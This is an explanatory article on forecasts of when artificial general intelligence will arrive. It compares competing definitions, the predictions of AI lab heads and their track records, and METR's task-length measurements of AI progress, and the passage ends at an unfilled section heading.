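# AGI within five years: what experts forecast, and why it differs from forecasts of narrow and generative AI

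## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. AI companies, academic researchers, professional forecasters and economists all publish dates for its arrival, and governments and investors plan around these dates, which vary widely. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. A few months earlier, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists had given a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

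These answers are more than two decades apart, partly because the forecasters disagree about technology. The gap also arises because the two forecasts have different targets and because the year given for an uncertain event can mean several things.

### AGI, narrow AI and generative AI

Narrow AI covers systems built for, or judged on, one kind of task. For example, DeepMind made AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. It transformed one area of biology, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. Generative AI covers models that produce text, code, images or sound, and the products built on them, such as ChatGPT, which can write an email or plan a holiday.

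Researchers have not agreed on any existing example of AGI. A hypothetical example is a single system that could keep a company's accounts, argue its contract disputes and then learn an unfamiliar desk job as a new employee would.

The same language model can appear in all three kinds of forecast. A prediction of its score on a mathematics test is a narrow forecast, a prediction of its maker's subscription revenue is about generative AI as a product, and a prediction that its successors will do any office job is about AGI.

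### Four definitions

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe AGI as a "family of related concepts" rather than a single threshold. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, has an unusual origin: language models wrote most of the prose, and the human researchers directed and checked it.)

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, sets a comparatively low bar he calls "minimal AGI", summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. OpenAI defined AGI in a charter that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The Forecasting Research Institute wrote another definition for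 its panel.

| Standard | Whose | What a system must do | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human cognition | Legg, in The Decoder | Handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | Not included | No limit stated |
| Most valuable work | OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Left open | No limit stated |
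| Every task | Grace and colleagues | Accomplish every task better than human workers, unaided | Included | Lower than a human worker's |
| Top professionals | Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | Up to five times that of human labour |

Even a single forecaster's dates depend on the definition of AGI. Legg gives minimal AGI an even chance by 2028, but expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that. OpenAI's definition is more open to dispute, since nobody has settled which work counts as valuable or how much of it makes up "most".

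The HLMI definition is deliberately strict. An earlier survey had required only that a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) required it to do all tasks, and at lower cost. Read literally, that includes installing the wiring in a new house. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require the wiring and allows a system to cost more than a person, but the system must beat very good professionals in every office occupation. It is hard to say which definition is stricter.

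Stricter definitions also don't always come with later dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the newest round of the HLMI survey, answered in December 2024, gives an even chance of HLMI by 2042. That is earlier than the panel's 2050, even though HLMI includes physical work and the panel's AGI does not. The comparison is rough because different people answered at different times, but it suggests that definitions cannot account for the whole disagreement. Sarma and colleagues take the same view, arguing that people who share a definition and the same data still arrive at very different dates.

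Loosely defined, AGI can mean something that already exists. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, has said that AGI is here, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* notes that he was using a modest definition, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered himself "70 to 80% there" on a much broader definition, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the idea that AGI is close.

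### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a forecast can predict any of three moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows. Transformation comes later still, when the technology measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security.

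Computer scientists and AI researchers usually forecast the capability, and economists the transformation. In the RAND review's example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Fewer forecasts of AGI deal with deployment. Deployment is the natural thing to predict for generative AI, because sales and user numbers measure it directly.

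The length of the gaps between the stages is disputed. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the gains appeared in sector-wide productivity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, might help with its own deployment. They cite the historical delays as a warning against confusing the stages, not as an estimate for AI.

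The stages are easy to confuse. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The RAND review nonetheless describes the answers as predicted dates for a milestone that requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have made the same mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition falls between the first two stages, because it requires the system to be on sale and its running costs to stay under a ceiling. A laboratory could therefore have a machine that meets Hassabis's description, with the full cognitive range of the human brain, but not the institute's definition.

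### What the year means

A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to many possible years for AGI's arrival, and any single year she quotes is a summary of those probabilities. The invented forecast below, made at the end of 2026, shows how much the quoted year depends on the choice of summary.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 11% |
| 2029 | 10% | 21% |
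| 2030 | 8% | 29% |
| 2031 | 7% | 36% |
| 2032 | 6% | 42% |
| 2033 | 5% | 47% |
| 2034 | 5% | 52% |
| 2035–2039 | 13% | 65% |
| 2040–2049 | 15% | 80% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 20% | 100% |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2029. The median is 2034, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The two differ because AGI cannot arrive before the present but could take a very long time, and the probability spread over those distant years makes the median later without changing the mode. A journalist could defensibly report either year as the one in which this forecaster expects AGI, although she gives a 79% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2029.

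A forecast counts as a *short timeline* here if it gives at least a 50% chance of AGI within five years, by the end of 2031. Her forecast gives 36%, so it doesn't count, although her most likely year is well within that period.

In the table, the running total passes 10% in 2028 and 25% in 2030. Someone who must prepare for a dangerous or disruptive technology may care more about those years than about the median, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. In the 2023 survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues, the respondents' combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

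Many public statements cannot be placed on such a table because they come without a probability. Legg gave an even chance by 2028, which is a median, but Hassabis said only two to three years, which could be his median, his most likely period or something looser.

A forecast can also change when it is conditional, meaning that it holds only if some stated thing happens. Suppose the invented forecaster answers on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2050. She gives that assumption an 80% probability, so her conditional median is the year when her cumulative probability passes half of that, or 40%. That year is 2032, two years earlier than her unconditional median, although her beliefs have not changed.

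The panel's 2050 is a conditional median of this sort. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and half of that is 40%, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. This figure is approximate because medians from two separate questions do not multiply exactly. The date with even odds overall would be later than 2050. The HLMI question had its own condition, that human science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes a catastrophe that would halt research.

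A group forecast also depends on how researchers combine the individual answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports its panel's median answer. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, and averaged the curves. Their 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require the analyst's judgement.

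A group's median also hides how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's earlier forecasts across all its questions and found that about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

### Deciding whether a forecast came true

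Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. They are difficult to write for AGI, and each attempt slightly changes what is being forecast. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on current events, chose a hard version of the Turing test, in which judges question a hidden machine and a hidden person and try to tell them apart. The judges must make a real effort to unmask the machine, and the person must come from the top 5% and have experts to consult. Legg proposes a broad set of human cognitive tasks, after which teams with full access to the system must spend months looking for a weakness without finding one.

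The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree that it exists. This avoids a brittle test, but it makes the 2050 date partly a forecast of what the panel will think. A cautious panel could take years to agree that a system had met the definition.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, uses four conditions to decide its main AGI question. In February 2026 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which finds the conditions both too strict and too loose. They require general robotic skill, which an AI would not need for remote office work. But they do not require long independent projects or original scientific insight, so a system might meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete criteria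 narrow what is being forecast, which probably makes such forecasts too early. The robotics condition has the opposite effect, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

Some questions about AGI settle quickly. Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* resolved as "No", and nobody needed to examine a machine because the question concerned only what companies announced. A "Yes" would therefore have been weak evidence that AGI existed, as Huang's remark illustrates.

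A more ambitious approach is to score AI systems on general intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors split general intelligence into ten abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its later GPT-5 scored 57%, with both scoring zero for storing long-term memories. In ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, co-author Adam Khoja then gave a 50% chance that a model would reach 95% by the end of 2028. Unlike most AGI forecasts, this one can be checked, though sceptics may deny that a model with such a score has general intelligence.

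Forecasts of narrow AI can be checked within a year or two because they name one measure and a near date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the answers of 421 people who had predicted, a year ahead, the best scores on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a set of cybersecurity problems, the forecasts were 20 points too low.

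Even these questions sometimes go wrong. Epoch AI had to correct one of the five results after publication, and another question, about how OpenAI would rate its models' persuasiveness, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

A good score on such questions also doesn't help much in deciding whose AGI date to believe. Most of the 421 expected HLMI fairly soon, but those who put it after 2030 did about as well as those who put it earlier, with no statistically significant difference. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that a person may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but AGI to take decades if she doubts that the benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

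## What the heads of AI laboratories predict

The best-known short timelines come from people who founded or run AI companies. Besides Hassabis and Legg, they include Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models; Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has his own AI business. Most of their dates fall before the end of the decade, but these forecasters have different kinds of machines in mind and differ in their confidence and reasons.

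### Demis Hassabis

Newspapers disagree about what Hassabis used to predict, and the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the history of his estimates disputed. The original interviews clear up most of the confusion.

In January 2025, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thought AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030, according to Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. By December his estimate was five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He repeated that range at Davos in January 2026, in remarks transcribed by Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, which moved the window to 2031–2036. At Stanford, shortly after Google's May developer conference, he said 2030 "plus or minus a year".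 In the October profile in WSJ Magazine, reprinted by Mint, AGI was two to three years off, in 2028 or 2029.

According to the profile, his estimate earlier in 2026 was three to five years. This fits the Stanford remark, since three to five years from mid-2026 is 2029 to 2031, but not what he said at Davos. His estimate shortened quickly during 2026. Over the whole period, however, it lengthened by several years and then shortened again, and the window he gave in October 2026 lies inside the one he gave in January 2025.

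Hassabis's reasons for the latest change are only partly clear. At Davos he said that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that one or two more big breakthroughs were probably necessary (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to progress with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. He has called today's agents a practice run for AGI. They are a reason to expect faster progress, but they do not obviously provide the breakthroughs he thought necessary nine months earlier.

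His definition is the most demanding of the five. An AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and at Davos he said this includes those of the greatest humans. It would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He then added physical intelligence, with elite athletes as the standard. The October profile mentions only the cognitive range of the human brain. If he no longer counts robotics, his forecast fell from 5–10 years to 2–3 partly because his definition became easier to meet.

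Hassabis also proposes what he calls the Einstein test. In the January 2025 interview, he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. The Free Press Journal describes a more exact version, in which researchers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports another version, taken from the WSJ profile, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 discoveries as the goal. Training data up to 1911 would already include special relativity, which a system with the 1901 cutoff would have to discover.

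The cutoff matters because modern text contains the answer. But far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of words that companies now use, so a system might fail because it had too little training data rather than because it lacked originality. Nearly every human would also fail the test. A pass would be impressive evidence of scientific creativity, but it would not show that the system could run an office or compose an opera.

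### Shane Legg

Legg's definition of AGI requires only typical human cognition. He already used this standard in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, where he expected AGI around 2028. In March 2024 he still saw an even chance of AGI by 2028, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). By December 2025 he was calling this standard "minimal AGI" but had not changed the date. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

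A forecaster who repeats the same forecast as time passes may have changed her mind about progress. Suppose that in early 2024 she gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, including a 10% chance by the end of 2026. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, 40 points remain out of a possible 90, so her estimate for the end of 2028 should fall to about 44%. She should stay at 50% only if progress has been somewhat better than she expected. The same reasoning applies to Legg, although he has not published a year-by-year breakdown.

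Legg's reason in 2024 was that large general-purpose models were steadily becoming more able. He said they still lacked slow, deliberate thought, in which they would make a plan, criticise it, act on it and plan again, but he expected them to develop it soon. By January 2026, in the interview with Kantrowitz, Hassabis was listing "thinking" among the techniques that already brought improvements. This counts modestly in Legg's favour, because he had identified a gap that developers then at least partly filled.

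Legg's date is for when AGI will exist, but he told the same 2024 audience that practical deployment was "decades away" because costs would have to fall and robotics would have to mature.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei prefers the phrases "powerful AI" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025) that he meant models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. They would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months, though the physical world would still limit them. He expected this in two, three or "maybe four years", between 2027 and 2029, with 70 or 80% confidence.

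Early in 2026 he told Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% sure the country of geniuses would exist within ten years. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. For programming, where a computer can test whether the work succeeds, he expected AI to handle whole projects within one or two years.

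The two figures are compatible. If he still held the 2025 estimate, he was leaving only 10 to 20 percentage points for the years between 2029 and the mid-2030s. It is unusual for a forecast to put most of the probability in the next few years and little just after them. It makes sense if he thinks the present method will either succeed soon or run into an obstacle that takes a long time to remove.

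His case rests on scaling. Around 2019 he and some colleagues, then at OpenAI, saw that fairly simple programs improved at all kinds of cognitive tasks when they received more computing power and data, and he extrapolates from that trend. In a mid-2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he argued that people misjudge such trends because something that doubles every six months is only one-sixteenth of the way to its goal two years before reaching it. The arithmetic is right, since two years contain four doublings. It explains how AGI could be near while looking distant, but it doesn't establish that AGI is near, because a trend that will flatten out a quarter of the way there looks the same at one-sixteenth.

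Patel pressed Amodei on why AI should progress differently on tasks that are hard to check, since a person who learns to program also gets better at work that nobody can grade automatically. Amodei answered that skills were already spreading from checkable tasks to the others, and that this was why he was almost sure. Much of his forecast depends on how far they spread.

### Sam Altman and Elon Musk

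In his most quoted statement, a January 2025 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The post gave no timeline, as VentureBeat (2025) noted. VentureBeat explained AGI using one of OpenAI's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". McKay, covering the same post in *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI*, used the definition from OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. A system could plausibly meet either definition without meeting the other.

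By the end of 2025, according to Kantrowitz, Altman had called AGI underdefined and said he wished everyone would agree that we had "whooshed by" it on the way to superintelligence. Kantrowitz raised this with Hassabis at Davos, and Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term", according to Marcus's transcript of the exchange.

According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk went further and announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Musk did not say which system he meant or define superintelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

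The table gives the most recent statements that carry a date or claim an arrival.

| Forecaster | When | What arrives | Stated chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis (October 2026) | 2028–2029 | Every human cognitive ability, up to a new theory of physics | None | Recent progress, especially with agents |
| Legg (September 2026) | By 2028 | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% | Steadily more able general-purpose models |
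| Amodei (March 2025) | 2027–2029 | Nobel-level ability in many fields and all remote work | 70–80% | Extrapolation from scaling |
| Amodei (early 2026) | Within ten years | The same | 90% | The same |
| Altman (late 2025) | Arguably already past | AGI, a term he calls underdefined | None | Existing models |
| Musk (November 2026) | Already here | Superintelligence, undefined | None | A claimed mathematical proof |

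DeepMind co-founders Legg and Hassabis both point to 2028, but for different events. Legg puts the stage closest to Hassabis's AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Their forecasts for roughly the same kind of AI therefore differ by several years.

Only Legg and Amodei have clearly given short timelines. Hassabis very probably has one too, though he has not given a number.

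### Claims that have come due

None of these AGI predictions has passed its deadline yet. The same people have also made shorter-term predictions, three of which had deadlines in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, marks all three as missed. The site sets out to log the "loudest" predictions, so the individual cases are more informative than its overall scorecard, which is a poor guide to how often laboratory heads are right.

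Amodei made the most precise prediction. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He later told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. But his original statement was not limited to some places, and it was wrong as a claim about programming in general.

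Many people also took him to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer programmers. He has a better defence against this criticism, because in the same answer in 2025 he had said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure. He told Patel that writing 90% of the lines is a "very weak criterion", far short of doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which is itself far short of removing 90% of the demand for engineers. Patel made the related point that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the code in one sense. We would have learned little about productivity even if the forecast had been correct.

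Altman's prediction was softer. In the post that McKay covered, he wrote that AI agents may start to "join the workforce" during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes the sentence hard to refute, and a single agent in a single firm could satisfy the first half, so the claim about output is the one worth testing. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Large effects on GDP and employment had still not appeared by October 2026. Neither finding is a direct measure of company output, and some software firms may well have changed a great deal, but together they suggest that Altman was too early about companies in general.

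Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He considered superintelligence to have arrived by November 2026, which would make his forecast less than a year late. The forecast has not come true by LeCun's reckoning, and it had no resolution criteria that could settle the disagreement.

Benjamin Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, rates the laboratory heads' predictions more favourably than the Ledger does. Looking back over 18 months of progress, he finds that the heads were mostly a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, AI experts and the public expected slower progress than occurred. His rule of thumb is that what the heads expected in six months took six to 18. The two assessments differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true ten months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a fairly good forecast. Todd's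 way of scoring is more useful for someone preparing for AGI.

Todd's rule covers short-range claims, and it is unclear how to apply it to AGI. Six months becoming as much as 18 could mean a fixed delay of up to a year, or that things take up to three times as long as the leaders say. Applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026, a fixed delay puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2030. A proportional delay extends that range to late 2035, well past the five-year mark.

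Another reason for caution is that people who always expect rapid progress will look accurate over any period when progress is rapid, as it was over the last 18 months. Todd himself argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now thinks he underestimated the pace. His verdict may be right, but a period of slower progress would be a harder test of the leaders' forecasts.

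Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and converse like human beings. All of that happened. However, this is his own recollection of the forecast, and he has also said that at the time he gave his view of scaling a 50/50 chance of being right.

### Self-interest and private information

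The people making these forecasts gain from them. Investors will pay more for a share in a company they expect to build AGI soon, ambitious researchers would rather work there, and ministers are more likely to ask its head for advice. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in 2026, according to Exame. He may still believe the dates he gives, but accuracy is not his only aim when he speaks publicly.

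The first reply is that laboratory heads know things that outsiders do not, for example about reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Patel observed that there was no publicly established law for how much a model improves with more reinforcement learning, as there was for the earlier stage, in which models learn from text. Amodei answered that Anthropic saw the same steady gains across a wide variety of tasks. If so, he had a good reason for confidence that independent forecasters lacked and had no way to check.

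Private information of this kind is most useful for short-range forecasts. Someone who has already used a model due for release next spring knows a lot about what AI will be able to do then, but much less about whether the methods behind it will still be working in 2030. Amodei's remaining doubt, about tasks whose results are hard to check, concerns that longer range.

The other common reply is that laboratory heads issue warnings that could cost them money. Just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe, and Amodei believes the delay had real commercial consequences. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 the company called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI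 #197*, Amodei has since published two essays on pacing development, the second of which describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. In a July post covered by Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), Hassabis complained that neither the industry nor society was allowing enough time to get the next step right.

These warnings are weaker evidence than they first appear. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win big business customers. Calling a product dangerously powerful also presents it as powerful. And a company loses less ground to competitors in a slowdown that binds all of them than by stopping alone. The delay of Claude is the most persuasive example, because Anthropic gave up an early lead that it could not be sure of recovering. But the delay is mainly evidence that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere,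 and he could be sincere and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

Self-interest also explains the pattern of the forecasts poorly. In January 2025 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, and a year later he said five to ten, though he led the same laboratory and faced the same competitors both times. By the time he said two to three, he had given up running the laboratory day to day. Legg has kept to 2028 throughout. If commercial pressure set the dates, we would expect them to follow the companies' needs more closely.

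A subtler selection bias seems more likely, because the people who found companies to build AGI are those who already think it is close. Hassabis had wanted to build such a system since boyhood, and Amodei already believed in scaling when he left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Their beliefs came before their financial stakes, which is some evidence of their honesty. But it also means that the heads of AI laboratories are not a neutral sample of informed opinion, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen in some other way.

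## METR's measurements of task length, and where the trend leads

Amodei's confidence rests partly on results that only his company has seen. The best-known public measurement of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Its researchers estimate the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has grown so quickly and steadily that many people use it to predict when far more capable AI will arrive. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's critique of the method, quotes the AI Futures Project, whose own forecast builds on the measure, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

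### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method because ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and their scores cannot be compared with one another. They wanted a single scale that covered both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a paragraph, and the models of 2025. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they chose task length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing any single step.

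METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, ideally by a factor of 30.

Skilled people, most of them professionals with about five years of experience, then made timed attempts at the tasks. METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

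Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands on a computer. A program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeeded less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 1. Its chance of completing a four-hour task is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Its chance on a 15-minute task is 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

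Finally, they plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the horizon had grown exponentially, doubling every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. People often misread the figure to mean that the AI works alone for 16 hours. At a 50% horizon, the chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

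### The newest figures

METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first four rows of the table come from that release, and their values are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information.

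| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1¾ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours | At the limit of the tasks |
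| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

The widening intervals mean that the estimates in the last few rows are less certain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, but by early 2026 the best models were completing most of the long tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, as Lee reports, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

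METR responded by adding harder tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), produced the figure for Astra. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, reports a similar, indirect estimate from Todd, who used an index of general capability to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

### Why the doubling times differ

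Forecasters quote doubling times for this trend that range from three months to seven. All of the following come from METR's work.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original 170 | 196 days in the later fit, 207 in the first |
| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged 228 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Original 170 | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged 228 | 89 days |
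| November 2026 update | Longer and more open-ended | About 3.6 months |

Most of the difference comes from the starting year. Leaving out the models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time on the original tasks from 196 days to 109. The rest comes from the choice of tasks. On the enlarged set, METR's horizon estimates were 35% and 57% shorter for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% longer for GPT-5. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

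Mistimed tasks can have the same effect. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, they got a doubling time of only about 70 days. The annotators had greatly underestimated how long the easiest problems take. This made the weaker models, which could solve only easy problems, look worse than they should have.

The recent acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises almost as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The time horizons of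 models in 2023 and 2024 were rising through the easier range, which makes their progress look faster than it was.

But progress stayed fast afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from one hour to five and a third hours, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. A comparison of two models with wide intervals is not conclusive, but the November figure of 3.6 months is similar. That figure is longer than January's 89 days, so METR's data do not show the doubling time shortening further during 2026.

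The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the times humans took on tasks in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide them by 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

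In METR's measurements, the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every four months over the last two or three years. Which rate is the better guide to the next five years depends on why progress sped up.

### A working month and a working year

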